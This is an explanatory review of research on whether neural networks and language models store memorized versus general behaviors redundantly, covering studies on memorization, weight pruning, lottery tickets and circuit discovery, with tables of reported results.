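Some memorized answers may depend on more components than the general rule does. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on questions that require two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They gave 5% of the training examples a wrong answer.

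The addition model learned to add before it learned the exceptions. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabeled problems, and it began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. (In grokking, other networks memorize first and learn the rule much later.) After memorizing the wrong answers, the model still computed many of the correct sums in an earlier layer and replaced them near the output.

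For the two-fact questions, the circuit Du and colleagues found for general answers appeared to be a subset of the one for memorized answers. Removing the information about the intermediate person, such as Adam's mentor, also harmed the memorized answers, although a model could in principle memorize the final answer without working out who the mentor is.

Ablating the attention heads most important for the two-fact questions hurt the general answers more than the memorized ones. This is unexpected if memorized answers need the rule's circuit and something more, because they should then be at least as fragile as the rule. Du and colleagues conclude that a memorized answer draws on several parts of the question and several intermediate results, so losing one leaves others that still point to the answer. The addition model gave a mixed result, since one pair of heads mattered more to the rule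 and another pair mattered about as much to the memorized answers but little to the rule.

The tasks may explain why this result differs from the one in image classifiers. A picture of a frog contains many clues, any of which might be enough to identify it. In a two-fact question, finding the mentor's crush requires knowing who the mentor is, so the model needs both steps however well it has learned the rule. Even so, the first step had some redundancy, since two heads in this model both attended to the first relationship in the question, and Du and colleagues had to ablate them together to break that step.

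### Odd strings and ordinary stories

Unlike wrong labels, the text that large language models memorize is neither rare nor noisy, according to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained language models on about 20,000 short stories and made them memorize additional text, which was either 100 ordinary stories or 100 stories with random strings of tokens attached, each repeated 128 times.

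They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and removed those neurons. One method, which estimates each neuron's contribution from gradients, was highly effective on the random strings but much less effective on the ordinary stories. On the random strings, it also did little damage to the model's predictions on other stories. Both methods damaged general ability more when the memorized text was an ordinary story.

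The amount of training was the same in both cases, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. An ordinary story uses words and grammar that the model learns anyway, and Ghosal and colleagues argue that the model stores the story partly by adjusting the same components. They prove that gradient descent favors this reuse in a simplified linear model, because it tends toward solutions with small weights. A memory stored this way would benefit from any spare pathways the general ability has, but it would also share any single point of failure.

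How easily a memory can be removed without side effects is therefore a poor measure of its redundancy. A memory that can be removed cleanly must be fairly separate from other abilities, but it could still have several pathways of its own. A memory entangled with other abilities could depend on a single attention head that is also necessary for ordinary prediction.

Ghosal and colleagues tried to confine memories to separate neurons by training a model in which repeated stories could change only one group of MLP neurons, while all other text changed only the rest. Removing the first group still worsened predictions on new stories, and the damage grew as training continued, because the two groups had adapted to each other.

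The paper takes its title from a gentler method, in which each story trained a group of neurons shared by all stories and its own selection from a reserved group. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained this way, removing the reserved neurons closed at least half of the gap in prediction error between repeated and new stories. Predictions on new stories were no worse than those of a model trained without repetition. As with example-tied dropout, the training method created this separation.

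### Directions that few examples use

Merullo and colleagues found a way to remove memorized text from an ordinary model without identifying each passage's neurons. Their method uses curvature, which is sharpness measured separately for each direction in which the weights can change. A memorized passage typically has high curvature in a few directions, because small changes there spoil the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so these directions looked flat when the researchers averaged curvature over a large body of text. Directions that many texts depend on still had high average curvature.

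In OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they removed low-curvature directions from the MLP blocks of three layers. The share of memorized training passages that the model could complete exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which they had not used to design the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model's predictions of ordinary text became somewhat worse. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

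| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple contrast between rules and memories, though the top and bottom of the table do. It follows general rules, but the model's performance on it fell more than its performance on recalling facts. The model may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or exact calculation may need precise structures that the model uses for little other text. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

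The method also does not count pathways. A low-curvature direction is one that matters for few texts. If a model could recite a passage using any one of ten such directions, the same edit would remove all ten. The results therefore show that general abilities depend more on shared directions than memorization does, much as Collins and colleagues found in image classifiers, but they do not show how many alternative pathways either kind of behavior has.

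In this experiment, the model's knowledge of common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while its accuracy on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78% relative to the original. This is consistent with practice making knowledge more robust but doesn't establish it, because the edit itself favors common facts. The researchers kept directions according to how much they matter across a large sample of text, and common facts appear there more often. The ranking by frequency was also approximate and came from an earlier model trained on different data.

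### What repetition changes

Repetition most clearly affects performance. Models recite a text more when it is repeated more often in training, which *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely corroborated finding in memorization research. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that, in models that always predict the next token from the text before it, recitation of repeated book excerpts grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions before leveling off. Until then, going from 10 to 20 repetitions would increase recitation about as much as going from 40 to 80.

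Even this effect depends on the training method. The two language models in *Apertus* (2025) were trained on some book passages up to 128 times but showed no exact memorization of them, because the training objective skipped selected tokens.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined how repetition relates to where Pythia models store text. They compared memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. For both groups, learning was strongest in the lower layers. The groups differed mainly in how other training text affected the memories.

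In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from other text tended to overwrite the frequent passages, especially in the first four layers, and repeating those passages restored them. These updates interfered much less with the rare passages. Eichin and colleagues infer that rare memories are stored in parts of the model that other updates don't change, so they don't need to be continually restored. They estimated these effects by simulating updates at saved checkpoints, because they didn't have the full training record.

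If this is right, a frequently repeated passage may be strongly memorized at the end of training only because the model kept seeing it. But the comparison doesn't show that repetition moves a passage to more vulnerable components. The rare group includes only passages that the model memorized from a few exposures. It would exclude rare passages that other text overwrote, so the remaining passages should show little interference whether or not repetition affects storage.

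Eichin and colleagues also tested how many components the memorized passages depended on. Setting a tiny fraction of its internal weights to zero stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reciting the sampled passages, while its error on other text rose only modestly. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on one attention head in the lower layers was enough to stop the recitation. This suggests a minimal joint cut of one, even though half of the memorized passages in the sample had occurred more than five times.

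Many routes may still lead to that head. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that a memorized paragraph is distributed over many triggers in the text and can't be traced to a single point in the model. If information from all the triggers has to pass through one head, the memory is widely distributed but easy to break. This matches the case in the first section's table where parallel routes lead into one shared component.

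The test for memorization also exaggerates fragility. Eichin and colleagues counted a passage as memorized only if the model reproduced 32 tokens in a row without error. If an ablation left the model with a 90% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would reproduce all 32 only about 3% of the time, despite having kept most of the passage. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

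Finding a small circuit that can recite memorized text doesn't show that recitation depends on few components, because other circuits may also be able to produce it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied memorized Wikipedia text in the language model GPT-Neo-125M. Circuits with at most 5% of the model's connections recovered at least 85% of its performance on their tests. The circuits that could start a memorized passage could also continue it, but those that only continued a passage could not start one. More than one circuit may therefore be sufficient for continuing a passage, unless the circuits share a necessary part.

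The evidence links generalization to signals that many units share, which helps a network withstand random damage, but it doesn't show that general rules have more independent pathways. It also leaves largely open how the amount of training affects redundancy, because memorized answers can be heavily practiced too. None of these studies trained a model on comparable passages repeated different numbers of times, matched the resulting margins, and then searched for the smallest set of components whose removal stopped the model from predicting each passage. If that set were larger for passages repeated 1,000 times than for those repeated 10 times, it would show that practice builds redundancy even for material that follows no rule.

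## Does pruning destroy rarely practiced behavior first?

Pruning experiments come close to the missing comparison between well-practiced and rarely practiced behaviors, because training data contain some things thousands of times and others only a few dozen times. If frequent practice builds spare pathways, rare behaviors should fail first as researchers remove weights. They usually do in image classifiers, but results for language models conflict. Researchers didn't count pathways in any of these experiments, so rare behaviors may fail first for other reasons.

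### How pruning chooses what to remove

Sparsity is the share of weights removed. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Activation-based methods also use the signals passing through the weights. SparseGPT, a common choice for language models, runs sample text through the network and removes weights so that each layer's output on that text changes as little as possible. It then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Wanda is similar but doesn't adjust the remaining weights. Gradient-based methods such as SNIP keep the weights to which the training error is most sensitive. Random pruning removes weights at random and serves as a baseline.

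The timing of pruning also matters, because pruning a trained network removes something it has learned, while pruning before or during training limits what it can learn.

### What average accuracy hides

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several sparsity levels, removing small weights gradually during training. For each test image, they compared the label that most of the unpruned networks chose with the label that most of the pruned networks chose. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar, whether or not either label was right. The results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, were:

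| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected | Pruning-identified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell by only four points, but accuracy on 637 classes changed significantly relative to the average, and the majority label changed for a tenth of the test images. The losses were more concentrated than the gains, with some classes falling much further than others typically rose.

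The effect at 30% sparsity may be mostly noise from images on which the networks were almost evenly split. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level should flag about 50 by chance. When Hooker and colleagues only rounded the weights to half precision, average accuracy changed by 0.03 points, but 58 classes and 2,019 images met the criteria. The effects at 70% and 90% sparsity are too large to be explained this way.

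The images affected by pruning were hard even for unpruned networks, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of the whole test set. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) or to require a fine distinction, such as between rock crabs and fiddler crabs (44% against 9%). In a collection of celebrity photographs, a disproportionate number of the affected images had rare attributes.

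Hooker and colleagues infer that networks use most of their capacity on unusual examples. If so, pruning would impair the classification of unusual images first, even if common images have no spare pathways, by the argument Morcos and colleagues made about memorization.

### Rare diseases

Medical images allow a more direct test because doctors see some conditions far more often than others. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained networks on two collections of chest X-rays, in which the number of training images per finding ranged from under 100 to over 70,000. They applied magnitude pruning to 30 networks per collection, without retraining. Average performance stayed roughly the same until they had removed about 60% of the weights.

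Scores generally fell earlier for rare diseases. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which its score first fell by 20% was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. At 95% sparsity, scores had also fallen more for rarer diseases, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections. Among the X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most, the five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common as in the other X-rays. Six radiologists rated the X-rays with the most disagreement as somewhat harder to diagnose, but the difference was not statistically significant.

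Under pruning, performance declined similarly on diseases that often occur together. Pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest) is much rarer than emphysema, but because the two often coincide, performance on them declined more similarly than their frequencies would suggest. Pathways learned for a common disease may help the network recognize a rarer one, although the network can also score well on one disease just by recognizing the other.

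*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four pruning methods, two network designs, and images of chests and skin lesions. Recognition of frequent conditions generally survived more pruning under all four methods, though the strength of the relationship varied. The researchers suggest that networks develop "richer and more redundant feature representations" for frequent diseases and rely on fewer pathways for rare ones.

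This is almost word for word the hypothesis, but Khalid and colleagues inferred the redundancy from the damage. They measured activity and gradients in one layer to find out why the heat maps used to explain the networks' diagnoses had deteriorated, but they didn't search for backup components or ablate components jointly.

Two of their methods, SNIP and GraSP, could not have removed spare pathways for these diseases, because the researchers pruned a network trained on everyday photographs before training it on the medical images. Under these methods, performance on rare diseases fell because the network had to learn to recognize them with fewer weights.

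The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of frequency. Both studies used average precision, which is high when a network ranks images with a disease above those without it. Random ranking gives a score roughly equal to the share of images with the condition. In one chest X-ray test set, that is 38% for "no finding" and 0.26% for the rarest disease. Suppose an unpruned network scores 0.60 on "no finding" and 0.10 on the rarest disease, and pruning removes half of its advantage over chance on each. The score then falls by 18% for "no finding" and 49% for the rarest disease, so only the rarest disease passes the 20% threshold.

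### Larger margins

Frequent classes might also survive because the network starts with larger margins on them. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much a group's error can rise when pruning moves the weights a distance d:

increase in error ≤ g·d + ½λd² + smaller terms.

Here g is the size of the gradient of the group's error, and λ is the greatest curvature of that error. Both tend to be larger for small groups. Training settles where the gradient over the whole dataset is zero, so the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, must cancel. If one of two groups is six times as large as the other, the smaller group's average gradient must be six times as large as the larger group's (unless both are zero).

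The margin affects the curvature. For a network choosing between two classes, the bound on λ includes a term proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives one class. The product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Small changes in the weights therefore do less harm to confident answers.

Tran and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier that predicts people's ethnicity from photographs. The largest group, with 42% of the images, had high accuracy and small gradients, and pruning barely affected it. The smallest group, with 7%, had lower accuracy and larger gradients, and pruning reduced its accuracy drastically.

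Training networks to equalize the groups' errors also made the groups' gradients and margins more alike. In one experiment at 90% sparsity, applying this method after pruning reduced the gap between the best and worst groups from 13.4 to 5 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% sparsity, the gap was slightly wider with the method than without it. These results make margins a plausible cause, but training for equal errors could also have changed the pathways.

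### Rules that protect frequent data

A pruning rule can disproportionately harm rare examples even when no behavior has a backup in the network. Suppose removing weight A raises the error by 1 on 1% of images, and removing weight B raises it by 0.1 on 50% of images. Removing A raises the average error by 0.01 and removing B raises it by 0.05, so a rule based on average error removes A first. The edit by Merullo and colleagues that removed memorized text worked on the same principle.

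SNIP measures sensitivity on training data, and SparseGPT is designed to preserve each layer's output on sample text, so both can favor whatever is most common in those data. Magnitude pruning doesn't use data, but it could have a similar bias if weight decay shrinks weights that affect few examples.

Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, showed that the pruning rule matters even when every class has the same number of images. They pruned image classifiers to between a half and a fiftieth of their weights and then retrained them. Heavy pruning by magnitude or gradient widened the gaps between strong and weak classes relative to average accuracy, while light pruning narrowed them. Random pruning narrowed the gaps at every level tested, so a loss of overall accuracy does not by itself harm weak classes most.

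The choice of pruning rule also affects memorized text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compared removing attention heads at random with removing them by a rule designed to protect prediction of ordinary text. The guided rule reduced recitation while largely preserving language ability. In GPT-2 XL, random pruning left fewer recited sequences than guided pruning (330 compared with 473), but it also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10 to 147.

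Khalid and colleagues saw the frequency trend under random pruning too, which counts against this explanation. But random pruning quickly made their networks perform very poorly, and at that level the low score that chance guessing gets on rare diseases could explain much of the trend.

### Harder examples

Rare things are often hard as well, and difficulty matters even when frequency is equal. Where Good and colleagues tested equal-sized classes, seeing fewer examples could not explain why the network did worse on some of them. Pruning also tended to widen the gaps between classes more on harder datasets.

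Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, tried to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty using 120,906 pruned image classifiers. In a regression that controlled for each class's accuracy before pruning, both rarity and visual complexity predicted lower accuracy afterwards. This suggests that frequency matters beyond difficulty, but the study measured complexity only by the variety of pixel values in an image. Classes with equal accuracy can also have different margins. In a separate experiment, a network classified every digit by one writer correctly before pruning but only 47.7% afterwards, while its average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%. Its correct predictions for that writer evidently had small margins or some other weakness before pruning.

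Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that language models also lose hard tasks first. They claim that small weights, which magnitude pruning removes first, are necessary for difficult tasks even when easy ones can do without them. On a multiple-choice test covering more than 50 subjects, pruning 14% of the weights in the language model Vicuna-7B did not reduce its accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples, but did when it contained none.

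In another version of the test, Yin and colleagues varied the number of answer options from two to four, and pruning did more damage with four. Adding options doesn't change how often the model has seen a fact or how many pathways lead to it, but it can introduce a stronger wrong answer, which makes the margin smaller. Fragility can therefore differ even when redundancy doesn't, although the lower chance score with four options again exaggerates relative losses.

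Another experiment varied training dose directly by pruning RoBERTa and then fine-tuning it on different amounts of data. Pruning did more harm when there was less data. Because the pruning came before the fine-tuning, this shows that the missing weights are more important for learning a task from few examples, not that a task learned from many examples has more backups.

### Facts fail before skills

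Pruning a language model damages its memory for facts before its ability to use information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured how much they could remove while losing no more than 5% of the original accuracy.

| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | 30% |
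| Answering web users' questions from memory | 40% |
| Answering trivia questions from a supplied text | 50% |
| Answering search queries from a supplied text | 60% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Using a supplied text that contradicts a known fact | 70% |

This order fits the hypothesis if almost every document gives practice in copying from the prompt, while most individual facts come up much less often. But Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models trained without pruning. These models never had the larger models' extra weights, so the pattern doesn't depend on spare copies in those weights. The researchers conclude that a small set of weights is enough for learning from the prompt, so this skill may survive heavy pruning because it doesn't need most of the network.

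Later work found similar damage to factual memory. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, showed significant losses on knowledge tasks at 25–30% sparsity, even though perplexity hardly rose. Some methods that removed weights in a fixed pattern cut the model's accuracy on one set of factual questions by over 97%. Instruction following, by contrast, sometimes improved.

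Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, tested six more recent models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at 50% sparsity. The pruned models often kept more of their ability to follow individual instructions than to satisfy every instruction in a prompt. One would expect this of any task with several requirements, since failing one requirement fails the whole task.

Pruning also hurt mathematical reasoning and programming. However, the models recovered part of the lost programming ability when they had 100 attempts at each problem instead of one. Pruning had made them less likely to write correct programs, but they could still write some, so failure on the first attempt overstates how much skill was lost.

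### Do rare facts fail before common ones?

Frequency varies more among facts than between facts and skills, and the evidence here is contradictory. In machine translation, *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021) found that pruning disproportionately harmed performance on rare inputs. Ning and colleagues found that pruned models usually kept broad academic knowledge better than specialized knowledge about particular characters, but they used a different test for each, so the questions may have differed in difficulty as well as rarity.

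Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite on a single test, PopQA, whose questions concern subjects of varying popularity. They used 11 methods to compress three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The compressed models still answered more questions correctly about popular subjects, but they had lost a larger share of their original correct answers on those subjects. Under methods that removed half the weights in a fixed pattern, the share of correct answers retained was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall figure for rare facts and 4 to 14 points below it for common facts. When 5% of one model's layers were removed, it lost 19% of the rare facts it had answered correctly and 38–40% of the others.

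If this reflects how models store facts, it is strong evidence against the hypothesis. But guessing might explain some of it. A model can sometimes guess an obscure person's nationality from the name, using a general pattern that survives pruning. Suppose a model guesses correctly on 10% of both rare and common questions, and recalls the answers to another 5% of the rare questions and 35% of the common ones. If pruning destroys four fifths of the recalled answers in each group but none of the correct guesses, accuracy falls from 15% to 11% on rare questions and from 45% to 17% on common ones. The model retains 73% of its original score on rare questions but only 38% on common ones. Rare facts would look much more robust to pruning, even though recall fell by the same proportion in both groups.

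Wu and colleagues didn't separate guesses from recalled facts in this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. On a second test, Head-to-Tail, the losses didn't consistently rise or fall with popularity. The rare facts that a model knows are also an unrepresentative sample of rare facts, like the rare passages Eichin and colleagues studied. These facts may have been the easiest to learn.

A model that fails to recall a fact may still have it stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least and most viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Large models had stored the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but the rare facts were harder to recall. Recall was also harder when a question departed from the patterns in the training data. A popular fact that appears in many wordings may therefore have more routes leading to it. This would be a form of redundancy, but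 because the result comes from intact models, it doesn't establish that any of those routes can replace another.

### A comparison at matched margins

An experiment could isolate redundancy by training a language model on invented facts that are difficult to guess, such as the birthplaces of imaginary people. It would randomly assign each fact to appear 10, 100 or 1,000 times, so that the rare facts are no harder than the common ones. It would then remove components at random, over many repetitions, rather than by a pruning rule that protects what the model learned from frequent data.

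To match the three groups' starting margins, the researchers should select facts using one wording of each question and measure the damage using another. Otherwise, some rare facts would be selected because their first measurement happened to be high, and their margins would drop on the second measurement even without pruning.

Different structures predict that different shares of the margin will remain. If each component has an even chance of surviving, the simplest cases are:

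| Structure behind the answer | Average share of the margin left |
|---|---|
| Chain of three components | 12.5% |
| Any number of contributions that add | 50% |
| Four interchangeable components, any one sufficient | 94% |

If facts seen 1,000 times kept a larger share of their starting margins than facts seen 10 times, the size of those margins could not explain the difference. A shorter chain of components still might, since a single component with no backup also leaves 50% on average. Damage to parts of the network that all the facts use would lower every share, too. To establish that the frequent facts had backups, the researchers would still have to ablate the suspected backups together.

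## Do winning lottery tickets show that a skill has spare copies?

Most of the pruning experiments above removed weights from a network to see which abilities survived. Other experiments prune a network and then train the remaining part again from the start. These subnetworks can match the full network with a small fraction of its weights. This doesn't show that the discarded weights held spare copies of the skill, but a related test could.

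### How to find a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task alone. It has to reach at least the full network's accuracy on new examples, in no more training steps. They called it a winning ticket because its starting weights happen to suit the task. Their procedure is:

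1. Give a network random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights. Record the result as a mask m, with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each weight that goes.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, so that the subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀ (each starting weight multiplied by its 1 or 0).
5. Train the subnetwork.

Repeating these steps in rounds finds smaller tickets than pruning once. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round leaves about 33% after five rounds and 11% after ten.

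In a network with 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits, tickets matched the original accuracy with as few as 3.6% of the weights, and those with about 21% learned fastest. Three CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained. The starting weights mattered too. When Frankle and Carbin kept the digit network's masks but drew new random weights, accuracy fell below the original when 21% of the weights remained, while the tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% remained.

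In deeper networks, the procedure failed at higher learning rates unless the rate rose gradually at the start of training. For larger networks, later researchers often used rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from an early training step instead of their initial values. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) also tested rewinding and found good tickets in large translation transformers with at least 67% of the weights removed.

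*Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) objects that some tickets matched only a full network that could have been trained better. It proposes that a ticket should also clearly outperform both the same subnetwork with new random weights and an ordinary small network with the same number of weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that winning tickets exist, but that nobody has a practical way to find them before training the full network.

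### Why a ticket is weak evidence of redundancy

Resetting the weights erases what the subnetwork has learned. If the subnetwork then learns the task again, this shows that a small set of weights is enough to learn the skill, but not what the discarded weights did in the trained network. They may have been idle, held part of the skill, or held a complete second copy.

A second copy is an unlikely explanation because the pruning rule removes the smallest weights. Exact copies would have weights of the same size, so the rule would not single out one copy for removal.

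Finding several winning tickets doesn't show that a skill has spare copies either. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, trained image classifiers from five sets of starting weights, with five runs for each set. Tickets from the same starting weights overlapped about as much as random sets of weights of the same size. (In the two small networks, the tickets they compared had already lost some accuracy.) The same starting weights evidently allow many solutions, but each ticket came from a separate training run, so the result doesn't show that one trained network contains several solutions at once.

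### Removing the ticket

A better test is to remove the ticket from the trained network and check whether the rest of the network still performs the skill, before and after retraining.

| Skill right after removal | Skill after retraining the remainder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | (no retraining necessary) | The remainder held a working copy |
| Disappears | Returns faster or more fully than in a new network of the same size | The remainder held something useful, but not a working copy |
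| Disappears | Returns no better than in a new network | The remainder offered only room to learn |

If the skill disappears when the ticket is removed, the network may still have had two copies that both relied on something in the ticket. The removal may also have damaged the network more broadly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. The test therefore needs an unrelated task as a control.

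Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, came close to this test with BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on narrower data) for nine language tasks. For each task, they pruned it as far as they could while keeping 90% of its performance, and called what remained the "good" subnetwork. They then built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the discarded parts, reset it to its weights from before fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it again.

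The outcome depended on what they had pruned. When they removed whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the retrained bad subnetworks scored 0.67 on average, about as well as two older kinds of language model. When they removed individual small weights, the bad subnetworks averaged only a little over 0.5. A BERT with random starting weights, pruned to the size of the first group of bad subnetworks, also averaged a little over 0.5. The discarded heads and blocks were therefore useful for learning the tasks, while the discarded small weights seem to have helped little more than random weights would.

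Even the better result doesn't show that the model had a spare copy of the skill, because the bad subnetworks had to learn the task again. They also shared parts with the good ones. Most good subnetworks contained over half of the model, so the discarded parts were too few to build a bad subnetwork of equal size, and Prasanna and colleagues added parts from the good one. For example, if the good subnetwork contains 60% of the model, a third of the bad one has to come from it.

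The good heads also varied between fine-tuning runs. Prasanna and colleagues found that most heads had low importance and that pruning any of them worked about equally well. As with any single ablation, this result doesn't distinguish backups from idle heads.

Makou and colleagues did the removal test without retraining. Their 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence each contained about 3% to 31% of the connections in a Pythia model. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six. This is fairly strong evidence against a complete spare copy. The search discards a connection if removing it barely changes the predictions, so it should have left one of two interchangeable copies outside the circuit. The exception would be copies that share a connection the search kept.

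The remainder failed on both common and rare tokens, so seeing a token more often did not give the models a spare way to copy it. In the four larger models, the circuits for common tokens were slightly smaller than those for rare ones. However, the models may learn copying as a single skill that applies to all tokens, so token frequency may be a poor measure of how much training they had on it. The animacy circuit that Punzo and colleagues removed had no strong backup either.

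### Many circuits for one task

A result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for circuits that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time.

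They conclude that the model contains several independent mechanisms, all active in normal operation. But removing either circuit left accuracy at about 46%, no better than guessing between two names. With the smaller circuit removed, the model still failed, though it kept 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections and roughly 30,000 others. So the larger circuit was not a backup for the smaller one, even though it could perform the task on its own. The 96 connections they share may have been essential, or the many other connections may have interfered. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, which would favor this outcome.

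Across 20 searches, the circuits had just 11 connections in common. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to near chance. The smallest working circuit reached 86.7% accuracy with three connections, which ran from the input through the first MLP block and head 7 of layer 10 to the output.

That head lowers the scores of words already in the text, and it normally works against the right name. With nothing else to direct its attention, it may lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the tiny circuit finds the answer by a method the intact model doesn't rely on.

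Chen and colleagues also removed these three connections from the intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. If connections count as components, the minimal joint cut is at most two. The large effect of the second removal is hard to explain, since the three connections form a chain that removing one already breaks. Accuracy well below 50% also means the damaged model tended to choose the wrong name, so the intervention did more than remove information.

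When Chen and colleagues removed all three connections from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. A new search that excluded the connections found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They did find good circuits without the connections when they searched separately on sentences that mention Mary first and sentences that mention John first. But within each group, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. These circuits are therefore weak evidence for alternative routes to the original skill.

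The margin confound also produces many circuits. In the earlier example of ten components with equal contributions, any four were enough, so there are 210 sufficient groups, and some pairs of groups share no components. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of arithmetic to prove that many different circuits exist. Their proof treats the output as a sum of many small contributions and relies on the margin to absorb small differences between the sums.

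Makou and colleagues favor the explanation that the model uses one mechanism with many variants. Connections that the search had selected for only one group of tokens improved copying for the other groups almost as much, but had no effect on their own. Most searches can't show whether a model uses one mechanism or several because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, they return a single circuit for each task either way.

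A search can even find a working subnetwork in a network that lacks the skill. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) started with a small network that had memorized arithmetic problems but failed on new ones. They got it to solve new problems by removing some connections and leaving the remaining weights unchanged. The intact network contained the connections for a general solution but did not use them that way. Finding a circuit that works alone is therefore not enough to show redundancy. The circuit must also keep the behavior going when the usual circuit is removed and the rest of the network is still running.

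### Surplus that pruning misses

Pruning can also miss redundancy. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and each supplies half of the output. Either neuron could supply all of it if its outgoing weight doubled, but removing one without making that change halves the output.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measured this kind of surplus in small networks. They ranked directions, meaning combined changes to many weights, by how much each alters the network's outputs. They then rebuilt the trained weights from only the k most influential directions and found the smallest k that restored performance to within a set tolerance.

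In one experiment, networks of various widths learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, so the teacher's width measured how much capacity the task required. Each extra neuron added 21 weights. It added about 10.8 necessary directions in networks narrower than the teacher, but only about 1.7 in wider ones. The number of weights that three pruning methods had to keep continued to grow in networks wider than the teacher.

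So the wider networks had a growing surplus that pruning could not remove, because it was spread over combinations of weights. Refitting the output weights after pruning closed much of the gap, as it would for the two neurons above. In networks that classified handwritten digits, the number of necessary directions kept growing with width, perhaps because the networks were not yet larger than the task required.

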